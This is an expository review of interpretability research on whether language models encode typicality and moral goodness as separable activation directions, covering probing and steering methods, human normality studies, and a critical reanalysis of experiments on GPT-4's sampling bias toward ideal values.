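# Whether Language Models Represent Typicality and Goodness as Separable Internal Directions

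## Directions inside a language model and what it means for two to be separable

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until these probabilities fit a large body of human writing. Nobody tells the network directly what is common, good or true, yet models give usable answers on all three, so some record of them must exist in the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, record those numbers and alter them while the model runs. Much of their work rests on the observation that many properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so that moving one way along a line means more of the property and moving the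 other way means less.

People tend to conflate how typical something is with how good it is. A language model might represent the two as directions that researchers can read and change independently, or it might represent something closer to a single blend of them. If it blends them, pushing the model toward better conduct would also shift its estimates of what people actually do. No study appears to have extracted a typicality direction and a goodness direction from one model and tested them against each other. The available evidence concerns related pairs, such as truth and likelihood, or moral and economic value, and how useful it is depends on what "separable" means.

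### Common, expected, typical, good, true

Lying is common and bad, while giving a kidney to a stranger is rare and good. With a little more detail, these two examples show the differences between seven properties that people often confuse in everyday speech.

| Property | Meaning | In the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often a word or event occurs in text or in the world | People lie every day; very few ever give a kidney to a stranger |
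| Likelihood | The probability the model gives to a piece of text in its context | After "she gave her kidney to a complete", the word "stranger" is likely, though the act is rare |
| Typicality | How representative an instance is of its category or situation | Pretending to like a present is a typical lie; forging a will is a much less typical one |
| Plausibility | How far one could expect an event to happen in the world, whatever the wording | That a neighbour lied this week is easy to believe; that the neighbour gave away a kidney is not |
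| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant something is | Surgery hurts; a flattering lie can be nice to hear |
| Goodness | Standing on an evaluative scale, here the moral one | The donation is morally good and the lie morally bad, however either feels |
| Truth | Whether a statement is the case | "Most people have lied" is true, though what it describes is bad |

The kind of goodness needs to be specified each time, since a sentence can be grammatically good and a bargain economically good. Truth also needs a narrow definition. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use the word only for the truth or falsehood of simple factual statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish true statements from commonly believed ones with their data. This limitation matters here because what people commonly believe is close to what is typical.

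### From a property to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For every token the model carries a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, from the bottom of the stack to the top. This list is the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, x. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, give the update that each layer performs, leaving aside normalisation and position information:

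y = x + Attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

next x = y + MLP(y)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the activation into probabilities for the next token.

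An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the input varies. The simplest recipe for finding one is the difference of means. Take a set of sentences about morally good acts and a set about morally bad ones, record the activation at the last token of each, and average within each set. If the averages are μ⁺ and μ⁻, then

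v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

where the division gives v a length of 1. The rest of the toolkit is short:

- Projection, x·v: the amount of the property in x.
- Cosine, (v·w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖): 1 if v and w point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite.
- Steering, x + αv: adds α units of the property.
- Directional ablation, x − (x·v)v: removes the component along v.
- Reversal, x − 2(x·v)v: flips that component to the same amount on the other side of zero.

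With x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the projection of x onto v is 3. Steering by 2 gives (5, 4), ablation gives (0, 4) and reversal gives (−3, 4). Ablation and reversal both use zero as the neutral point, which is correct only if ordinary activations are centred on zero along v. Suppose good acts project at 6 and bad ones at 4. Ablation then moves both to 0, and reversal moves them to −6 and −4, so both operations put good and bad acts below the original value for bad acts.

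One can also find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two sets apart. Logistic regression, the usual method, may not return the direction along which the property varies. Marks and Tegmark explain that if a second feature varies in the data along a line not perpendicular to truth, the fit tilts away from that feature to reduce its interference. This gives the best dividing boundary, but the boundary's perpendicular can differ from the truth direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalizes the point. Under a change of coordinates h → Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, whereas a probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw. The two are different kinds of object, though they are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of d numbers.

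The difference of means also picks up confounders, which are properties that correlate with the target in the data. This may be its most serious weakness for typicality and goodness. Suppose that a model represents the two on perpendicular axes, that half the acts in the dataset are typical, and that 80 per cent of the typical acts are good, compared with 20 per cent of the atypical ones. The average typical act then exceeds the average atypical act by one unit of typicality and 0.6 units of goodness. Likewise, the average good act exceeds the average bad act by one unit of goodness and 0.6 units of typicality. The two estimated directions are therefore (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with a cosine of 0.88. Someone who computed that cosine would conclude that the model barely distinguishes the two properties, even though the overlap comes entirely from the choice of sentences.

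Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, measured this effect in a vision-language model, which places images and captions in a common space. They compared directions for 256 visual concepts. The overlap between directions, measured as the root-mean-square cosine between pairs, was .171 when they used differences of means. It fell to .111 when they estimated all the directions jointly, so that each had to account for the others. The confounded difference-of-means directions were better classifiers, with an average AUROC of .907, against .868 for the directions from their full method, which also trains the space to keep concepts apart. (AUROC measures how well a score ranks positives above negatives, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is fully reversed.) A direction that can use every correlated cue will often classify well, so high accuracy does not show that a direction captures only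 its intended concept.

### The angle and the readout

Two properties are separable if each can be read and changed independently of the other, and entangled if not. Concern about entanglement arises with the Valence-Assent Axis, a proposed direction that represents both goodness and truth, and with value entanglement, the mixing of moral value with grammatical and economic value. Four tests help show whether two properties are separable: the angle between their directions, whether each can be read independently, whether changing one leaves the other unchanged, and whether the directions still work on new data.

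Measuring the angle between two directions v and w is the easiest way to test whether they are separable. If they are perpendicular, then w·(x + αv) = w·x, so steering an activation x along v doesn't change its projection on w, at least at that layer. If both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.3, each unit of steering along v adds 0.3 to the projection on w.

A small cosine is weaker evidence of separability than it seems, because almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.02 between a typicality direction and a goodness direction would therefore be typical of two random vectors. Even a cosine of 0.3, which sounds small, would be nearly twenty standard deviations from zero. For the vision-language result, which uses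 a 256-dimensional space, the standard deviation would be about 0.06.

The angle between two directions also depends on the inner product used to measure it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes an influential proposal by Park and colleagues. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values corresponds to a well-defined output. Gender and language are an example, since a noun can be masculine or feminine in either English or French. They then choose a "causal inner product" that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. In practice, this means replacing v·w with vᵀΣ⁻¹w to correct for the covariance Σ of the model's output vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero values of this product as a sign of approximate separability.

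The concepts of typicality and moral goodness easily meet Park's definition, since all four combinations of common or rare with good or bad exist. This doesn't establish that a model's directions for them are perpendicular, and the construction is hard to apply to them because it starts from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Truthfulness has no such pairs, and presumably neither does typicality. Researchers also dispute how informative the corrected angle is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Golechha and colleagues that this kind of correction can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. Yao and colleagues add that angles have no fixed meaning at some places inside a transformer, since rescaling the query and key vectors within attention can change the cosines between them without changing the model's output.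 That particular rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, which is one reason to take measurements there.

The readout test requires stimuli in which typicality and goodness are uncorrelated, with about equal numbers of actions in four categories: common and good (thanking a bus driver), common and bad (lying), rare and good (donating a kidney), and rare and bad (poisoning a well). A typicality probe passes if its AUROC is high for typicality and close to 0.5 for goodness, and a goodness probe must show the reverse.

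It is tempting to skip the balancing and simply correlate the two projections over whatever text is to hand. A two-dimensional example shows why this fails. Let v = (1, 0) and w = (0.3, 0.95), with a cosine of about 0.30, or an angle of some 72 degrees. Let the data form two equal clusters centred at +10 and −10 on the first axis, with noise of variance 1 on both axes. The variance is then 100 + 1 = 101 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The correlation between the projections is

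vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw) = (0.3 × 101) / √(101 × (0.09 × 101 + 0.9025)) = 30.3 / 31.8 ≈ 0.95

where Σ is now the covariance of the data. Within either cluster Σ is the identity matrix and the correlation drops to 0.30, the cosine. The rest comes from the gap between the clusters, which is so wide that even a slight lean of w toward the first axis picks it up. If one cluster held ordinary decent behaviour and the other exotic atrocities, typicality and goodness scores would agree almost perfectly in a model whose two directions were far apart. Correlated projections therefore do not show that two directions coincide.

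Projections on perpendicular directions can also be strongly correlated. If the clusters are at (10, 10) and (−10, −10), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but the projections on them correlate at 100/101, or about 0.99. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves more generally, for three or more dimensions, that we cannot infer whether the projections on two vectors are statistically independent from whether the vectors are perpendicular, or infer the angle between the vectors from the independence of the projections.

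### Causal effect and transfer

A successful readout shows that information is present in an activation, but not whether later layers use it. The causal test is to change the activation along v and check that outputs related to v's property change while outputs related to the other property stay the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the second condition, causal selectivity, as Pr(z | ℓ + αv) = Pr(z | ℓ), where ℓ is the activation and z is any attribute causally unrelated to the one that v represents.

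*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that being able to read a concept accurately from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to change it without changing others. The researchers generated sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain) and controlled how strongly any two were correlated. In two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, linear probes for each concept predicted it accurately and were at chance on the others. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features, also produced features that mostly responded to one concept. The researchers then steered the best feature for each concept and divided the effect on that concept by the summed effects on the others. Across feature types and models, this ratio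 averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, where any value below 1 means that the side effects add up to more than the intended effect.

When they steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of 0.98 or above). The features did not interact, yet each still moved several concepts, so a lack of interference between two interventions does not show that either is selective. The experiment used small models and sentences from an artificial grammar, and it steered with autoencoder features at five times their normal maximum rather than difference-of-means directions at gentle strength. Still, it shows that even a nearly ideal readout of a concept does not guarantee selective control over it.

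Classification accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a direction has any causal effect. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark fitted a logistic regression probe and a difference-of-means direction on the same statements about cities, then added each to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, logistic regression scored .13 and the difference of means .77, though the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap nearly vanished in the larger LLaMA-2-70B (.55 against .58), so it does not depend on the methods alone. Conversely, a direction fitted to probable against improbable text classified truth worse than chance on some datasets but still scored .70 as an intervention in the 13B model.

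Perpendicular directions can fail the causal test because a network keeps computing after the intervention. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly the other appeared in the model's activations. It proposes a stricter condition, representational independence, under which ablating either direction leaves the other's expression unchanged. In the two-cluster example, the problem occurs even without further layers. Ablating v sets the first coordinate to zero, which also removes the difference of 6 between the clusters along w. An ablation that removes two readouts at once therefore doesn't prove that there is a single direction, and neither does a high correlation.

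The fourth test is whether these results hold on data unlike the data used to find the directions, and often they do not. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth axis to affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. This happened because the truth direction for negated statements points partly opposite to the one for affirmative statements (cosine −0.415).

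Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found less tidy reversals. In Gemma 3 27B, they fitted a factuality direction and an ethics direction, which comes close to moral goodness, to yes-or-no questions asked with no preceding conversation. Both separated right from wrong answers well, but both flipped after a few exchanges in which the user declared it "opposite day". The researchers suspected that the directions had only tracked which answer was expected, so they refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day examples included. Results for general science questions then stayed stable through long conversations, but those for questions on the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has conscious experience, still reversed. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in one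 conversation. They tested the ethics direction only on opposite day, so it is unknown how far the stronger result, from the refitted factuality direction, applies to goodness.

A claim about two directions transfers to new kinds of text only if the relation between them does too. A typicality direction and a goodness direction might each carry over from short sentences to dialogue while the angle between them, or the side effects of steering, changed.

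### How far the linear picture holds

All these tools depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of the input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has clear counterexamples. The weak one is hard to refute, since any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers limit each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. Researchers should also specify whether they claim that the model forms a representation, which a probe can show, or that it uses one, which takes an intervention to show. The claim that typicality and goodness are separable "in language models" would be too broad by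 this standard.

The survey also reports that theory explains linear structure best at the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch. The survey summarises work by Merullo and colleagues, who found linear representations for pairs that often occur together in training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Whether a relation has a linear form therefore seems to depend on frequency. If that pattern is general, a direction fitted to familiar acts may fit unusual ones badly, which would confound any study of typicality.

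Days of the week and months are the best-known counterexample to the idea that all features are one-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found them arranged in circles, which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use for calendar arithmetic. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim have since shown in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the ring, the output changed in steps, and moving partway toward the next day barely altered the hour the model predicted for an event. Straight lines could have the same problem. Typicality comes in degrees, but the midpoint between the average typical case and the average odd one may not represent "moderately typical".

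Truth may also take up several dimensions. A concept cone is the set of all combinations λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ of k perpendicular unit vectors, where every λ is at least zero and one or more are positive, such that every direction in the set produces the same behavioural effect. The idea comes from work on how models refuse harmful requests. Yu and colleagues applied it to factual statements that the model had to answer with "Yes" or "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating directions sampled from cones of one to five dimensions switched the model's correct answers every time. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 100 per cent for one and two dimensions and fell to 27 per cent for five. However, the method selects vectors that turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. A vector for agreement would also do this, so the cones may represent agreement rather than truth.

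Vicidomini reaches a similar view of truth from readout alone. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, a single axis had an AUROC of 0.938, close to the 0.989 of a probe that could use every dimension. On a mixture of more obscure and more varied statements, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. A single direction misses more when it has to cover more kinds of material, and moral goodness covers many kinds.

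A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some overlap is therefore unavoidable once a model has more concepts than dimensions, and uses this to explain why the same steering vector works on one input and fails on another. However, a space can hold far more directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a model can store and still read linearly may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. Small overlaps are therefore normal, but the limited number of dimensions does not force any particular pair, such as typicality and goodness, to overlap heavily.

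*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reasonably calls the claim that all features are clean, universal directions "almost certainly false", but treats directions as useful approximations for many features that people can name. This matters when interpreting a null result in a test of separability. If goodness fills several dimensions and someone ablates only one of them, an unchanged typicality score could mean that the two properties are independent, but it could equally mean that most of the representation of goodness was still there.

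## Typical and ideal in what people and models call normal

People mix typicality and goodness when they judge what is normal, and language models learn from text that people wrote. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 online participants about 20 everyday amounts, such as hours of television watched a day or lies told in a week. About a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal and a third gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount, so participants apparently thought the average person watches an abnormal amount.

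The normal amount was on the ideal side of the average for 15 of the 20 questions, and for 14 of those it lay between the average and the ideal. In one exception, participants thought a doctor was 17.8 minutes late on average and should ideally be 4 minutes late, but they considered 18.5 minutes normal. Bear and Knobe then predicted the normal amounts from the average and ideal amounts on a logarithmic scale, with coefficients of 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal. The average alone explained 93 per cent of the variance between questions, and adding the ideal raised this to 96 per cent. People seem to start from the average and adjust it somewhat toward the ideal.

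The English word "normal" can also mean "acceptable", which might explain the result, so Bear and Knobe tried two measures that avoid the word. In the first, participants said at what point an amount starts to count as large. The ideal had little influence on their answers (a coefficient of 0.04, against 0.97 for the average). The second used short descriptions of grandmothers, dogs, salads and five other categories. Some participants rated how average each example was, some how ideal, and some how good, paradigmatic or prototypical. Prototypicality rose by 0.52 points for each point of averageness and by 0.39 for each point of idealness. The most average grandmother liked baking and reading but was sometimes grumpy. Participants rated a sweeter one, who knits and tells stories, as less average but more prototypical.

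In their last study, Bear and Knobe varied which lengths of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", were common and which length earned the best grade. Participants saw 100 pictures of stagnars, each with a letter grade for how well it worked for hunting. When participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, their answers were influenced by both the average length (0.23) and the ideal length (0.32). When other participants had to show an average stagnar, their answers followed the true average (0.50) and moved slightly away from the ideal (−0.17). Bear and Knobe call the notion of normality "undifferentiated", but people who had seen the same material could still report the average without any pull toward the ideal.

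This creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to extract a typicality direction from a language model. If researchers ask people to label acts as typical or atypical, the labels may already reflect how good people think the acts are. Asking how often each act occurs would be safer, but not entirely safe, because how common something is can also change how good it seems. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, found this effect in four studies with 591 participants. People who learn that a feature is common in an animal often suppose that it serves some function, and then judge that the animal ought to have it.

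### What comes to mind first

*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2020) examined what people think of first, rather than what they call normal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues based the main study of this effect in language models on those experiments. They first released it as *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), then presented an expanded version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

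Sivaprasad and colleagues also describe the human experiment. Its 1,200 participants saw 100 amounts of time that people spend on an invented activity called flubbing, each with a health grade. For some participants the high amounts earned the best grades, for others the low amounts, and for the rest the middle ones. Participants then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. This number differed from their estimate of the average when the ideal was high or low, and matched it when the ideal was in the middle. The formula that fitted best multiplies frequency by an exponential of value:

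P(x) ∝ f(x) · e^v(x)

where f(x) is how frequent the amount x is and v(x) is how good it is. An amount with a frequency of zero never comes to mind under this formula, however good it would be.

The same researchers asked people for the average, the ideal and the first number to come to mind for 40 everyday amounts. In 29 cases the first number was on the ideal side of the average.

### The same questions for GPT-4

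Sivaprasad and colleagues put these questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in three separate prompts. One asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day and another for the ideal number. The third told the model to enter the first number that came to mind and to be spontaneous, then gave the question without the word "average" or "ideal". If A is the reported average, I the ideal and S this last answer, or sample, then the shift toward the ideal is

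α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

and the normalised shift is α̂ = α / |A − I|. A value of 0 means that the sample equals the average and 1 that it equals the ideal. Negative values are shifts away from the ideal, and values above 1 overshoot it.

In the 2024 version, the sample shifted toward the ideal for 24 of the 36 questions that GPT-4 answered consistently. The researchers give a p-value of 0.033. This is a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be 0.065. The samples themselves are a bigger problem, as a comparison with people's answers to the same questions shows:

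| Question | People: average, ideal, first number | α̂ | GPT-4: average, ideal, sample | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV a day | 3.38, 1.63, 2.87 | 0.29 | 3.36, 1.85, 3.25 | 0.07 |
| Lies a week | 9.57, 1.17, 8.44 | 0.13 | 8.46, 0, 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Calories a day | 2,226, 1,900, 1,859 | 1.13 | 2,400, 2,000, 3.7 | 5.99 |
| Phone checks a day | 28.6, 7.7, 16.6 | 0.57 | 79.4, 22.2, 3.6 | 1.33 |
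| Hours of sleep a night | 6.69, 7.84, 7.32 | 0.55 | 7.4, 7.7, 3.2 | −14 |
| Car washes a year | 10.77, 12.85, 11.31 | 0.26 | 12.02, 12.00, 3.34 | 434 |

GPT-4's samples are close to 3 for almost every question, and 25 of the 36 lie between 2.4 and 3.8. For calories, the normalised shift is (2400 − 3.7) / 400 = 5.99, which counts as a strong pull toward the ideal even though 3.7 calories, about the energy in one grape, is an implausible answer. For car washes, the average and the ideal are nearly identical, so dividing by the gap between them produces a shift of 434. *Exploring Value Biases* also miscalculates the shift for television, its main example. It reports 0.92, but its formula gives (3.36 − 3.25) / (3.36 − 1.85) = 0.07. Measuring from the ideal instead of from the average gives roughly the larger number.

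A program that answered "3" to every question would beat GPT-4 on this test. Its answer would be on the ideal side of the average for 26 of the 36 questions, with a one-sided p-value of 0.006. The ideal is lower than the average for 30 of the questions, and the average for those is usually well above 3, so almost any small number counts as a shift toward the ideal. At temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token, all 40 of GPT-4's samples lie between 2 and 4, and 30 are exactly 3. GPT-4 most likely followed the instruction to name a spontaneous number, and what the number was for had little effect on its answers.

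The same fault affects another of the study's findings. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that the shifts of people and GPT-4 do not correlate (−0.02) and conclude that the two have different values. With numbers like 434 and −14 in the data, the correlation would be weak evidence of whether their values differ.

The April 2025 revision has the same problem. It covers 500 amounts in ten domains, and the sample is on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the 444 that gave usable answers, or 68 per cent, compared with 67 per cent before. A majority this large is very unlikely to arise by chance, but a model that always answers with small numbers could also produce it. The revision lists the new questions without the answers to each, so readers cannot check whether the samples still cluster around 3. It also reprints the original 36 rows, including the value of 3.7 calories. Five other models,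 including GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, pass the same test, but the same objection applies to them. Shuffling the samples between questions would be an easy check, because a real pull toward each question's own ideal should mostly disappear.

*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, an informal replication on a personal project page from May 2026, dropped the instruction to be spontaneous and asked GPT-4o mini plain questions, such as how many hours a person sleeps in a night. Only 11 of 25 answers shifted toward the ideal, and several equalled both the average and the ideal. Ten runs per question on one small model is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the suspicion that the original wording produced much of the effect.

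Two other experiments in the revision avoid the problem with small numbers. In the first, GPT-4 estimated recovery times for 34 sets of symptoms, and its samples varied with the question, from 2.0 to 12.1. They shifted from the average toward the ideal in 25 cases, stayed at the average in six and moved away from the ideal in three. However, 16 of the 25 shifts were half a unit or less. GPT-4 often gave an average such as 12.5 and then 12 for both the ideal and the sample, so rounding down may explain some of these small shifts.

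The second experiment reused Bear and Knobe's 48 descriptions of grandmothers, dogs and other categories. GPT-4's prototypicality rating was on the ideal side of its averageness rating for 39 of the 46 descriptions where the two could differ. The prototypicality score includes a question about whether something is a "good example", which invites an evaluation. A regression on the published ratings that uses only the answers to "prototypical example" gives coefficients of 0.59 for averageness and 0.49 for idealness, close to the human 0.52 and 0.39. A teacher who inspires every student and marks with remarkable speed scored 1 out of 7 for averageness but 6.5 for prototypicality. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 rates as people do. It is less clear that GPT-4 arrived at the pattern independently, since Bear and Knobe's descriptions and conclusions had been public for years and may have been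 in its training data.

### An invented hobby

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from prompts about "glubbing", a hobby that Sivaprasad and colleagues invented. Each prompt listed 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. The 2024 version of the paper gives the standard deviation as 10, and the revision gives it as 15. The correct figure is probably 15, since the 100 values in one published prompt have a standard deviation of 14.2.

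Every value in the list had a grade from A+ to D−, except in the first version of the neutral condition. In the positive condition, doctors recommended glubbing and longer hours had better grades. In the negative condition, doctors warned against too much of it and shorter hours had better grades. The neutral condition tested for effects unrelated to the ideal, and in its revised version middling hours had the best grades. After reading the list, GPT-4 either reported the average or picked a number of hours, with a hundred runs of each task.

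GPT-4 reported an average close to 45 in every condition. In the first version of the experiment, its samples averaged 46.7 in the positive condition and 36.5 in the negative one. The samples did not differ significantly from the average in the neutral condition or when the grades were random.

This design rules out the trivial explanation for the everyday questions, that the model defaults to a particular number, because it would then give that number whether glubbing was healthy or not. GPT-4's correct averages also show that it did not misread the list, and it could not have recalled the answer because the hobby is invented.

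The effect persisted across several changes to the prompt. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for a number, and the samples were between 39.1 and 43.6 in the negative condition and between 46.3 and 47.8 in the positive one. Even when they asked for a sample that followed the distribution, the results were 42.9 (negative) and 47.8 (positive). When they raised the mean of the list in steps from 45 to 545, the samples rose with it and always fell on the side of the mean with better grades. The size of the shift varied erratically, from 1 to 44 hours in the positive condition.

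The upward and downward shifts also differ greatly in size. GPT-4 moved down by 8.5 hours but up by only 1.7, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. Meta's Llama-3-70B behaved much like GPT-4. Two models from the French company Mistral AI, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, showed the opposite imbalance, rising to about 54 hours in the positive condition but not falling in the negative one. Mixtral's samples in the negative condition averaged 46.9 hours, against a reported average of 45.2, a statistically significant shift away from the ideal. The project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that the pull toward the ideal grows with model size and with training on human preferences, but leaves open whether the ideals come from that training or from the original text.

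The shift might instead arise because a prompt full of medical advice leads the model to treat "pick a number" as a request for a sensible number of hours. Its answer would then be reasonable and wouldn't distort the facts. The prompt's request for a sample from the distribution is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't conclusive. *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* tested GPT-4o mini on a few invented activities and told it to use only the observed values and ignore the grades. The shift nearly disappeared (−0.007 on the normalised scale). If that result holds for larger models, the pull toward the ideal depends heavily on how the model interprets the question.

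Another possibility is that models are bad at sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this weakness to the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. Such a model can state a distribution correctly, but its individual answers do not reproduce it. This could explain why GPT-4's samples miss the average it reports, and why they vary so little at temperature zero, with a standard deviation across runs of only about 2 hours. Poor sampling would not by itself make the answers follow the grades, but it might magnify a small preference. If the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, a slight change in which answer is most likely will move the whole set of samples.

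### One blend or two quantities

Suppose the glubbing shift is real. The model might hold a record of how common each number of hours is and another of how good it is, and combine them only when it answers. Or it might hold a single blended sense of what is normal. Samples alone cannot tell us which, and the formula from the human experiments shows why. Let the hours follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and let value change in a straight line, v(x) = βx. Then

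f(x) · e^(βx) ∝ exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) · exp(βx) ∝ exp(−(x − (μ + βσ²))² / 2σ²)

The result is another bell curve, with the same width and a mean shifted by βσ². With σ = 15, GPT-4's drop from 45 to 36.5 requires β ≈ −0.038, because −0.038 × 225 ≈ −8.5. One network could store frequency and value along separate directions and combine them in its last layer, while another could store only one curve centred on 36.5. Both would produce each number with the same probability, so samples alone could not distinguish them.

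Asking for the average rules out the second network, which would have no way to answer "45". But it does not rule out a third network, which represents what is normal as a blend of the typical and the ideal and calculates the average separately when asked. This calculation is easy in the glubbing experiment because the prompt contains all 100 values. For everyday amounts, a model may have memorized the average from a sentence in its training data. A correct average therefore does not show that the model represents typicality as a separate property.

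Other kinds of judgement make the evidence less clear. Sivaprasad and colleagues had a model rate how likely a given number of hours was to belong to the glubbing distribution, which is a question only about frequency. The ratings rose with the number of hours when more glubbing was good (a correlation of 0.22) and fell when it was bad (−0.65). Value therefore affected this answer, although it had not affected the average. This could happen in a model that has two separate quantities and combines them only for some questions, or in one that has a single blended quantity and a separate method for averages.

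For the same reason, calling GPT-4's prototypes a "unified representation", as the revision does, is premature. The ratings show that typicality and goodness both affect the answer, but only measurements inside the model can show where in the network the two combine. If they are separate, changing the grades should move the activations along one direction and changing the listed hours should move them along another, at least before the layer where they combine. Steering along the first direction should then shift the sample but leave the reported average at 45.

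## Word frequency and category typicality inside the model

Word frequency is the easiest property to look for inside a model, because it can be measured by counting words in the training text, without human judgement. Its internal direction is also the best documented. Category typicality, the sense in which a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, is closer to the everyday meaning of "typical", but researchers have had much more trouble finding it.

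### How the output layer stores frequency

The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token, known as its output embedding. A token's score is the inner product of this vector with the final activation, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Just before this step, a normalisation layer rescales the activation and, in many older models, adds a fixed vector b, the bias. If h is the rescaled activation and w is a word's output embedding, the word's score is

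w·(h + b) = w·h + w·b

The first term depends on the text so far, while the second gives each word a baseline that is the same in every context.

This head start follows word frequency, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. In GPT-2 small, w·b had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often each word occurs in the training text. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.)

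Removing b lowered the probability of common words and raised that of rare ones, so the model's average predictions became flatter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these predictions and the true word frequencies, which is 0 when the two match, rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.17 in the two largest GPT-2 models. Removing b also raised GPT-2 small's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, from 19.4 to 65.9. In GPT-2 large, halving b made the generated text slightly more varied and barely changed the perplexity (12.7 to 12.9).

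Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, showed why a direction of this kind should exist at all. If h now stands for the final activation including any bias, the probability of word w in context x satisfies

log P(w | x) = w·hₓ − log Zₓ

where Zₓ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now average both sides over many contexts. The average of log Zₓ is the same for every word, so a word's average log probability is a linear function of its output embedding, along the direction of the average activation. That much is exact. The main approximation is to replace the average log probability with the log of the average probability. In four GPT-style models, the resulting linear fit explained between 86 and 89 per cent of the variance. The direction is also sparse, in that only a few of the embedding's dimensions contribute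 much to it.

As a causal test, Cho and colleagues edited a single token's output embedding along this direction, aiming to multiply or divide the token's average probability by a chosen factor of up to 20. The resulting probability was off target by an average factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2 and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 3 when they left the embedding alone. The edit changes the model's weights rather than its activations, but it shows that the direction controls the output.

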